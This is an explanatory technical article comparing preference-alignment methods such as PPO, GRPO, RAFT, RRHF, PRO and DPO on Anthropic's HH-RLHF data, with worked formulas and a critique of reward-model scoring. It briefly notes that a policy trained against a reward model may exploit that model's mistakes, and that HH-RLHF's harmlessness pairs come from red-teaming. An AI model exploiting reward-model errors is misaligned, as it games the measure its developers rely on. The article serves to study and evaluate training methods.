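# Comparing preference-alignment methods on helpfulness and harmlessness data with automatic metrics

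## The data, the reward model and the shape of a comparison

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers use people's choices between answers to change how a language model replies. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will pick, then use its predictions to train the first. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many ways to get the same effect that are simpler or need less computation. To compare these methods on common data, they very often use HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless"), a public collection of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Each item has a conversation, two candidate replies to its last message, and a label showing which reply counts as more helpful or less harmful.

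Most of these papers rank methods by automatic scores, mainly the score that a reward model (the second model in the RLHF recipe) gives each answer. The rankings conflict: a method that leads in one paper ranks below plain imitation of the preferred answers in another, though both papers appear to use the same data.

### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the comparisons were collected. Workers from two online labour markets, Mechanical Turk and Upwork, held typed conversations with a model. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded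 the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

Workers compared replies in two separate tasks, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the helpfulness task, they asked the model for advice or for help with a text task, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as "red teaming", they tried to get the model to use toxic language or assist with something like a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply so that they could follow a successful attack through to the end. The "chosen" answer in a harmlessness pair is therefore the one the worker did not pick.

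Bai and colleagues point out that under this arrangement helpfulness conversations tend to improve as they go on and attack conversations tend to get worse, so the attack data contains little that would teach a model what a good reply to a bad request looks like. Anthropic also didn't define "helpful" or "harmful" for the workers and relied on their intuition, which produced variety but also noisy labels.

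Almost all the answers came from 52-billion-parameter models, at three stages of the project. Anthropic began with a lightly adapted model that behaved much like a plain language model with some example dialogues in its prompt. It then used rejection sampling, in which the model generated several answers, usually 16, and an early reward model selected among them before the workers saw any. Finally, it put RLHF-trained models into the interface and updated them about once a week for five weeks. The names of the four public subsets reflect these stages. *CLHA* (2024), which introduces its own training method, gives the subsets' exact sizes.

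| Subset | Source of the answers | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless-base | first model, under attack | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| helpful-base | first model | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| helpful-rejection-sampled | best of several answers | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| helpful-online | RLHF models, refreshed weekly | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| All four | | 160,800 | 8,552 |

About 73% of the pairs are helpfulness comparisons, so an average over the full test set mostly measures helpfulness. A method that improved only on attacks would raise that average only slightly.

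The two answers in a pair can be close in quality. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) reprints an example in which a person wants to learn to play horseshoes. The model says that a game has two players and six or eight horseshoes, and the person asks what else they need and what the rules are. The chosen answer reads "We also need two stakes and six horseshoes." The rejected one explains that horseshoes are metal or plastic discs of various weights, and that beginners often throw the lighter ones. Neither gives the rules. The chosen answer names the missing equipment, but a reasonable person could prefer the other. The paper illustrates this with two imagined judges, one leaning toward each answer.

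"HH-RLHF" can refer to different versions of the dataset in different papers. Some differences are only in how the data is counted. *RLTHF* (2025) reports 161,000 training pairs, while *Leftover Lunch* (2023) reports 170,000 instances, which is roughly the total with the test pairs included. Other papers changed the data itself. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used only the two base subsets. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) dropped everything longer than 512 tokens and kept 70,781 training pairs; the sizes suggest that it also started from the base subsets. *Suan* (2026) filtered the data down to 50,000 pairs. For one version, *CLHA* added a third answer from ChatGPT to every prompt.

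Some repackaged versions contain no attacks. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trained on a mixture that includes 115,396 helpful-only pairs, and the loader documented on PyTorch's *hh rlhf helpful* page fetches a helpful-only version by default. For testing, *Pref-CTRL* (2026) uses 1,000 randomly drawn prompts. Two papers that both "evaluate on HH-RLHF" may therefore share few test prompts and may measure different mixes of helpfulness and harmlessness.

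Researchers still use the dataset widely despite these problems. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that over 1,000 works had cited it and that developers had trained more than 200 models on it. Of 100 of the most relevant citing papers, fewer than half were about safety, and most treated the data as a benchmark for optimization methods or cited it as background. *Pref-CTRL* calls it one of the most popular datasets for alignment, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, lists it first among well-known preference datasets. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses it to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a model years newer than the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), however, places HH-RLHF in the first generation of such datasets and notes that the answers came from models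 that were weak by 2025 standards.

### Policy, supervised fine-tuning and KL divergence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a *policy* and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. In HH-RLHF, the prompt is the entire conversation up to and including the person's last message.

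The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, notes that this is the same loss as in a model's original training on raw text, except that the prompt's tokens do not count, so the model learns to write replies and not to predict questions. On HH-RLHF, SFT usually means imitating the chosen answers, as in *RLTHF*, while the rejected answers go unused. That makes SFT the natural baseline. It gets the same conversations as the preference methods but never learns what the worse answer looked like. If a preference method cannot beat it, the rejected answers have added nothing that the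 score can detect.

KL divergence measures how far training has moved a policy $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if training has not changed the model's answer probabilities. Suppose a model could give only two answers to some prompt, each with probability 50%, and training shifted the probabilities to 90% and 10%. The divergence would be $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers sample answers from the trained policy and average the log-ratio.

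How far a policy moves from its starting model matters because the reward model was trained on a particular set of answers, which Anthropic's models wrote during one project. The further the policy moves, the less its output may resemble those answers.

### The reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into one number, $r(x, y)$. Workers supplied choices and not numbers, so there is no correct score to train towards. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gets around this by turning a gap between two scores into a probability. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one,

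$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))}}.$$

Equal scores mean a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. (Bai and colleagues also convert gaps into the Elo ratings familiar from chess, where a gap of 1 comes to about 174 points.)

Training lowers the loss $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$, averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The size of the gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to $1 - P$, so it is nearly three times as large for a pair the model ranks wrongly by 1 as for a pair it ranks correctly by 1.

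The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The constant can even differ between prompts, because the two answers in a training pair always share a prompt. If we add 5 to the score of every answer to the horseshoe question and subtract 3 from the score of every answer to a question about tax, the model fits the data exactly as well as before. A score of −1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and a higher score on one question than on another need not mean a better answer. Two methods' average scores can be compared by subtraction if they come from the same prompts and the same reward model, because each prompt's offset then cancels. The offsets may not cancel between averages from papers with different test prompts or different reward models.

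Even a properly computed difference in average reward does not determine the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's. Suppose a method scores 4 points higher on a quarter of the prompts and ties on the rest. Its average lead is 1 point, which the logistic formula converts to a 73% win rate. Applied to each prompt separately, the formula predicts a 98% preference on that quarter and 50% elsewhere, or about 62% overall.

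Bai and colleagues compared the reward models' predicted probabilities with workers' choices on held-back comparisons. The probabilities were very nearly right for models trained only on helpfulness data and slightly under-confident for those trained on the mixture. This held for ordinary scores, but the same paper found significant failures once training pushed a policy's scores much higher. The reward model's accuracy on single pairs is mediocre. Anthropic's final version picked the chosen answer in 74% of the base test pairs, 70% of the rejection-sampled ones and 67% of the online ones, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues read the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. An average over a thousand prompts can still be far more reliable than any single comparison, provided the errors are not all in the same direction. If the reward model scores a certain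 tone too highly, for example, and one training method happens to produce that tone, adding prompts will not correct the error.

### The shape of a comparison

In the usual experiment, researchers train copies of one base model on the same preference data, each with a different method. Every copy then answers the same test prompts, and a reward model scores the answers. They report each method's average score or its win rate against a baseline, often with an n-gram metric such as BLEU or ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer.

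*S2T-RLHF* (2026), for example, trains on HH-RLHF and compares its method with ordinary RLHF by win rate, using a stronger reward model, RM-Gemma-7B, that was not used in training. Such a *held-out reward model* is useful because a policy trained to raise one model's score may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) separates the roles more thoroughly. GPT-5.1 writes the example answers, a small Qwen model is the policy, a Gemma model evaluates features of the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the results. The paper acknowledges that this reduces circularity but does not remove the judge's own stylistic preferences.

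It is hard to compare methods while holding everything else equal. In *Leftover Lunch*, PPO (the reinforcement-learning algorithm of standard RLHF) ran for 2.6 times as many training steps as the methods that learn from a fixed dataset, not counting the computation needed to generate fresh answers. The paper also compared its own 7-billion-parameter models with an outside model that has 6 billion. There may be good reasons for both choices, since PPO works differently and may need the extra steps. But a gap in scores then reflects the training budget and starting model as well as the method.

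A higher score for one method means at least that a particular reward model scores its answers above another method's on a particular set of prompts. Concluding that it is the better way to align a model requires more. The gap has to persist in a second training run, and it has to come from the method rather than the data version or the training budget. The workers who labelled the data would have to prefer the answers that the reward model scores higher, even when those answers are unlike any they saw. Their choices would also have to reflect helpfulness and harmlessness. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and the conflicting rankings suggest that at least one of them often fails.

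## Training on the model's own scored answers: PPO and rejection sampling

The reward model that scores finished policies can also be used to train them. Supervised fine-tuning on HH-RLHF trains the policy to imitate answers that Anthropic's models wrote. PPO, rejection sampling and related methods take only the prompts from the dataset at this stage. The policy writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Earlier stages usually use the dataset's answers, training the starting model on the chosen answers and the reward model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

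Unlike SFT, which does not use the reward model, all of these methods directly raise reward-model scores, the kind of number that papers later report. They differ in how they use those scores to change the policy. Reinforcement learning makes some sampled answers more likely and others less likely, while rejection sampling trains the policy to imitate only the highest-scoring answers.

### PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy $\pi$ to raise

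$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

which is the average reward of its answers minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, normally the SFT model. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. For a single answer, this amounts to replacing the reward model's score with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

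Suppose an answer scores 1.0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the answer 20 times as probable. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is about 0.3 and the penalized reward is about 0.7. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) call the penalty crucial because answers become less coherent without it.

An answer is a series of discrete token choices, so training cannot backpropagate the reward directly through the text. Instead, it uses a *policy gradient*, which samples an answer and then raises or lowers the log-probability of its tokens in proportion to their *advantage*, or how much better or worse the result was than expected. Lambert notes that all the algorithms in this family share that form. They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of an update.

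One round of PPO goes as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the frozen starting model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. A *value model* predicts, at every token, what reward the unfinished answer will end up with. Comparing predictions with results gives each token an advantage.
4. The policy takes a few gradient steps on the batch, the value model trains to predict better, and the next round begins with fresh answers.

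In the simplest version, if the value model predicts 0.5 halfway through an answer and the answer ends with a reward of 0.9, the next token has an advantage of 0.4. Most implementations can replace part of the actual result with the value model's later predictions, which makes the estimate less noisy but passes on the value model's errors. When Ahmadian and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as they relied more on the predictions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) suggests that a value model may be hard to train because the reward model usually scores only the end of an answer, while the value model has to be accurate at every token.

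The name "proximal" refers to the limit on updates. Because PPO takes several steps on one batch, the answers soon come from a slightly outdated policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and $A$ its advantage. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated range and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the updates raise its probability, but once it passes 0.12 the token's gradient drops to zero. If its advantage is negative, the gradient stops below 0.08. The limit applies only to movement in the intended direction. A token whose probability has drifted the wrong way still gets the full correction.

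In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed clipping for tasks such as teaching simulated robots to walk. They scaled the results on seven of these tasks so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. With no limit on updates, it averaged −0.39, which was below zero because of a very low score on one task.

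Those were small networks. After pretraining and SFT, a language model puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues argue that destructively large updates are much less likely. In their experiments, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off, if anything, raised the reward slightly.

PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value model. If each has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, their weights take up 56 gigabytes. The policy and the value model also need memory for their gradients and optimizer state.

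### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, needs no value model. It treats the whole answer as one action and multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by $R(x,y) - b$, where $b$ is a *baseline*, for example the average of all rewards so far in training. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one, so a uniform push on every answer cancels out. But it makes the updates less noisy. Without a baseline, if every reward lay between 4 and 6, each update would push the sampled answer up, even if it was the worst one.

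A reward model's scores can be offset by a different amount for each prompt, so an average over all prompts is an awkward baseline for preference data. Comparing several answers to the same prompt cancels the offset.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does this by sampling $K$ answers to each prompt. The baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other $K-1$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

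Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the gradient estimate correct on average. (In practice the KL penalty goes into each reward first.)

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}.$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO in post-training for a much larger model.

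Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt, and they score 0.2, 1.0, −0.4 and 0.8. RLOO subtracts the average of the other three scores from each score. For the answer that scored 1.0, the others average 0.2, so its advantage is 0.80. The four advantages, in order, are −0.27, 0.80, −1.07 and 0.53. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.4, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.55, which gives −0.37, 1.10, −1.46 and 0.73.

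On a single prompt, the two sets of advantages differ only by a constant factor. Lambert proves that RLOO's advantage is $K/(K-1)$ times the difference between an answer's score and the group's mean score.

If the four scores had been 0.02, 0.10, −0.04 and 0.08, RLOO's advantages would be a tenth as large and GRPO's would be unchanged. This could be a drawback on HH-RLHF, because GRPO can give a very small gap in score as much weight as a large gap on another prompt, even though the small gap is weak evidence of which answer people would prefer. If all the scores in a group are identical, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes only the KL term to the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this for problems that a model always or never solves. Exact ties should be rare with a reward model's continuous scores.

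The original GRPO also averages the loss over each answer's tokens. If two answers have the same advantage, each token in a 50-token answer gets twice the update of a token in a 100-token answer. A long bad answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

### Best-of-n fine-tuning and RAFT

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning replaces all of this with ordinary SFT on selected answers. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), repeat three steps until the reward stops rising:

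1. The current model writes $K$ answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores them, and the highest-scored answer to each prompt stays in the training set.
3. The current model trains on those answers with the SFT loss.

Their experiments on HH-RLHF used batches of 2,048 prompts, with $K$ set to 8, 16 or 32. At $K = 32$, each round generated 65,536 answers and trained on 2,048 of them. The library described in *OpenRLHF* (2024) implements the method similarly.

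On the four-answer example, the methods multiply the gradient of each answer's log-probability by these weights:

| Reward | RAFT | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −1.07 | −1.46 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

RAFT trains only on the answer that scored 1.0. Raising that answer's probability lowers the total probability of all the others, but the update doesn't distinguish good alternatives from bad ones. The answer that scored 0.8 gets the same weight as the one that scored −0.4, even though the reward model's formula gives only a 55% chance that people would prefer the 1.0 answer to the 0.8 one. RAFT also discards the −0.4 answer, which has the largest weight in both reinforcement-learning columns and could have helped the policy learn what to avoid.

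Increasing $K$ produces better training answers, with quickly diminishing returns. If all rewards lie between 0 and $B$, Dong and colleagues show that the best of $K$ answers beats the policy's average by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log K}$$

on average. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 8 answers to 32 quadruples the sampling and raises the limit by 29%, and doubling it would take 4,096 answers. A bell-shaped distribution of rewards gives a similar picture: the best of 8 answers is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above and the best of 32 is 2.07 above. Answers far above the average are so rare that each further step up takes many more samples.

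This is why RAFT works in rounds. Each round of fine-tuning improves the policy's average answer, so the next best-of-$K$ selection draws from better answers. Reaching the same answers by increasing $K$ for the original policy would take much more compute.

Papers use similar names for procedures that lack this feature. In *best-of-n* sampling, the system generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that many papers include it as a baseline for RLHF, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged and takes more computation for every question. *One-round best-of-n fine-tuning* trains the model once on answers selected this way, all sampled from the starting policy. *RS-DPO* (2024) uses this procedure as its "rejection sampling" baseline.

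*DeepSeekMath* tested how much fresh samples matter, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and maths problems. One version trained on correct answers from the starting model, and the other on correct answers from the latest model at each stage of training. They did about equally well early on, but the version with fresh answers ended up well ahead. If the same holds for dialogue, a paper that reports a single round as RAFT will understate what the method can do.

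### Statistical rejection sampling

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, and the tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the idea to John von Neumann in 1951. The original method draws samples from a distribution that is easy to sample from, then randomly discards some so that the rest follow a different distribution. Always keeping the highest-scoring answer is a cruder procedure. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) returned to the statistical version in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* and named their method RSO.

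They start from PPO's objective, which has an exact solution. The policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting policy could give only the four answers in the example, each with probability 25%, and $\beta$ were 0.5, the best policy would give them with probabilities of about 10%, 52%, 3% and 35%. RAFT's selection rule pushes the probability of the answer that scored 1.0 towards 100%.

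Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ over all possible answers, but RSO can draw approximate samples from it. The SFT model writes a pool of candidates, and RSO accepts each one with probability

$$e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among candidates not yet accepted. In the example, the acceptance probabilities on the first pass are 0.20, 1, 0.06 and 0.67. If too few candidates get through, RSO makes another pass over the rest with a new $r_{\max}$. Liu and colleagues generated 64 candidates per prompt and kept 8.

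RSO then pairs the accepted answers, and the reward model labels the better one in each pair. The policy trains on these pairs with a ranking loss, which raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. Unlike RAFT, RSO therefore learns from answers that lose a comparison. *RS-DPO* similarly forms all pairs from a set of sampled answers, keeps those whose reward gap exceeds a threshold, and trains on them with a ranking loss.

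The parameter $\beta$ reflects how far the developer trusts the reward model. As it approaches zero, RSO accepts only the highest-scored answers, so best-of-n selection is a special case. As it grows very large, RSO accepts everything. Liu and colleagues criticize best-of-n for relying on the reward model with nothing to limit that reliance. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, they tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. The same reward model selected the training answers and judged the results, so the test could not show whether a higher $\beta$ protects against that model's mistakes.

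### The case for each family

Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT is more stable than PPO and needs less memory. Generating, scoring and training are separate steps, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, and anyone who can run SFT on a model can run RAFT on it. With PPO, they ran out of memory on eight 48-gigabyte GPUs when they tried a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and they had to train with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

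RAFT also has few settings to tune, and researchers can read the selected answers before training on them, so they may notice if the reward model gives high scores for silly reasons. RAFT's memory advantage is smaller over RLOO and GRPO, which have no value model but still need the policy, the reward model and usually the frozen starting model.

Researchers disagree about how well RAFT tolerates noise in the reward model. RAFT uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting them changes nothing, and Dong and colleagues hypothesized that it would also withstand noisy rewards better than PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues tested RAFT against RLOO by adding random noise to every score. At standard deviations of 3 and 5, RAFT's reward dropped far more than RLOO's. This is a lot of noise, since a gap of 3 between two scores normally indicates a strong preference. But the result makes sense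 because RAFT learns only from the top-scored answer, and random noise, unlike a change of scale, can put the wrong answer on top.

Ahmadian and colleagues also found RAFT more sensitive than RLOO to the KL penalty. With two answers per prompt and a heavy penalty, RAFT reached a lower reward and still moved further from the starting model. This may be because the penalty in RAFT can only change which answer is selected, and the model then takes a full fine-tuning step on that answer, however large its penalty was. In RLOO, the penalty changes the size of the update and can reverse its direction.

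The main argument for reinforcement learning, as the table shows, is that it uses every answer it generates, including the bad ones. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO outperformed repeatedly fine-tuning the model on newly generated correct answers, and attributes this to GRPO varying the strength of rewards and penalties. However, the comparison does not isolate that effect, because GRPO learned from a reward model's scores while the fine-tuning method used a simple check of the final answer.

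The other argument is that the policy has to explore by sampling its own answers, because a fixed dataset cannot contain everything a better policy might write. PPO does this continually, drawing each batch from the latest policy. *Llama 2* (2023) contrasts the two methods in terms of depth and breadth. PPO draws one answer per prompt from a model that keeps changing, while rejection sampling draws many from a model that stays fixed for the round. RAFT gets much of the same benefit by sampling new answers every round, while one-round fine-tuning gets none of it.

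It is less clear whether exploration finds much new behaviour. After GRPO training, the majority answer across several attempts by *DeepSeekMath*'s model was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not rise. Training apparently made right answers more frequent without adding many that the model could not produce before.

Developers can use both families together. The *Llama 2* team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning for the early RLHF versions of its chat model, and later applied PPO to the resulting model.

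## Training on ranked answers: RRHF, PRO and DPO

PPO and rejection sampling both require the policy to generate new answers and a reward model to score them. Ranking-based methods can train on existing answers. They take two or more ranked answers to the same prompt and make the better answers more probable relative to the worse ones. An HH-RLHF pair is a ranking of two answers, so these methods can use it directly, and they learn from the rejected answer as well, which SFT does not.

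Suppose people rank three answers A, B and C from best to worst, and the policy gives their tokens average log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.0 and −1.5. The policy correctly ranks C last but puts B above A. RRHF and PRO correct this error in different ways.

### RRHF

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF* (short for "rank responses to align human feedback"), score an answer by its average log-probability per token:

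$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length. The division matters because every token adds a negative number, so a total falls as an answer gets longer. A 20-token answer at −1.2 per token totals −24, while a 60-token answer at −1.0 per token totals −60, even though its tokens are individually more probable.

The ranking loss goes through every pair of answers and adds up the amounts by which a worse answer's score exceeds a better one's:

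$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j).$$

The rewards $r_i$ can come from a reward model or from people, and only their order matters. In the example, B's score exceeds A's by 0.2 and C's score is below both, so the loss is 0.2. Training raises A's score and lowers B's at the same rate, and C has no effect. Once A's score reaches B's, the ranking loss is zero and no longer changes either score.

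A function of this shape, flat at zero and then rising in a straight line, is called a hinge. Many hinge losses include a margin, which keeps the loss above zero until A's score exceeds B's by a set amount. Yuan and colleagues left out the margin because they got good results without it and tuning it took time.

The second part of the loss imitates the best answer, exactly as SFT does:

$$L = L_{\text{rank}} - \sum_t \log \pi(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t}).$$

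RRHF gives the ranking and imitation parts of its loss equal weight. Weights of 10 and 100 on the ranking part did worse in early trials. If A has 50 tokens, the imitation part as printed comes to 60, against 0.2 for the ranking part. Even averaged over the tokens, it would be 1.2. Once every pair is in the right order, only the imitation part contributes to the loss. If the policy wrote the candidates, RRHF then amounts to one round of best-of-n fine-tuning. The RRHF paper similarly describes the method as a best-of-n learner.

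The answers can come from the policy, another model or a person. In the main experiments on HH-RLHF, each prompt had four answers from the starting model plus the dataset's chosen and rejected answers, giving 15 pairs. Because sampling normally happens before training, only the policy has to be in memory during training. Yuan and colleagues argue that this also removes the need for a KL penalty. But the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so only the imitation part limits that movement.

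### PRO

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, use the same average log-probabilities but compare each answer with all the answers ranked below it at once. With $p_1$ for the best answer and $p_n$ for the worst, PRO's ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}.$$

For three answers the calculation has two steps:

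1. A competes with B and C. The exponentials of the three scores are 0.301, 0.368 and 0.223, so A's share of the total is 34% and its contribution to the loss is $-\ln 0.34$, or about 1.09.
2. A drops out and B competes with C. B's share is 62%, which adds 0.47.

The total is about 1.56. Multiplying the two shares gives 21%, the probability of the order A, B, C under the Plackett–Luce model. This model treats a ranking as the result of repeatedly picking a favourite from what is left. If all three scores were equal, the probability would be one in six. With only two answers, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, with average log-probabilities in place of rewards.

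RRHF's ranking loss pushes A up and B down with equal force. PRO's loss pushes A up with a force of 0.66 and C down with a force of 0.63. It hardly moves B, because the contrast with A pushes B down while the contrast with C pushes it up.

RRHF's ranking loss is zero once the answers are in the right order, but PRO's approaches zero only as the gaps between their scores grow without limit. If A and B swapped scores, the order would be right, but PRO's loss would only fall from 1.56 to 1.44. The scores are average log-probabilities, which cannot rise above zero, so eventually the gaps can widen only if the worse answers become less probable.

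PRO therefore adds an SFT term on the best answer to keep the text fluent. For $n$ answers, its weight is $0.05(n-1)^2$, which is 0.05 for an HH-RLHF pair, 0.2 for three answers and 0.8 for five.

Song and colleagues also wanted the loss to penalize a much worse answer more heavily than a near tie. When a reward model is available, they divide each score by a "temperature", the reciprocal of the reward gap:

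$$T_k^i = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i} \quad (i > k), \qquad T_k^k = \min_{i>k} T_k^i.$$

Dividing by this number means multiplying by the gap. (Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, print the gap the other way round, which would make the temperatures negative.)

The formula does not always push harder against the worse answer. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 2.0, 1.5 and 0. In the first step, the formula multiplies B's score by 0.5 and the scores of A and C by 2. The scores are log-probabilities, which are negative, so doubling C's score lowers it from −1.5 to −3 and shrinks its share of the total. The push against C in that step falls from 0.25 to 0.13, while the push against B, whose reward is close to A's, stays at 0.41. When the reward gaps are well below 1, the worse answer gets the stronger push. Song and colleagues report that the temperatures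 helped significantly when they trained without the SFT term and somewhat when they trained with it.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from PPO's objective, reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to turn it into a loss on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

1. For any reward $r$, the exact solution that RSO approximates by sampling is
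$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$
DPO papers call the starting model $\pi_0$ the *reference model*. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:
$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$
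3. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and applying the usual reward-model loss gives
$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$
where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

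In effect, DPO trains a reward model that scores an answer as $\beta$ times its *log-ratio*, the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since training began. Fitting this reward model to the comparisons trains the policy at the same time.

Suppose A is preferred to B, and A is now 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model (a log-ratio of +2), while B is 0.37 times as probable (a log-ratio of −1). With $\beta = 0.1$, the scores are 0.2 and −0.1. The gap of 0.3 gives a 57% predicted probability that A is preferred. The loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were zero.

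A predicted preference of 90% would require a log-ratio gap of 22, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 3.5 billion. The change per token is small because DPO uses totals over whole answers. If each answer has 100 tokens, a gap of 22 is an average change of 0.11 per token.

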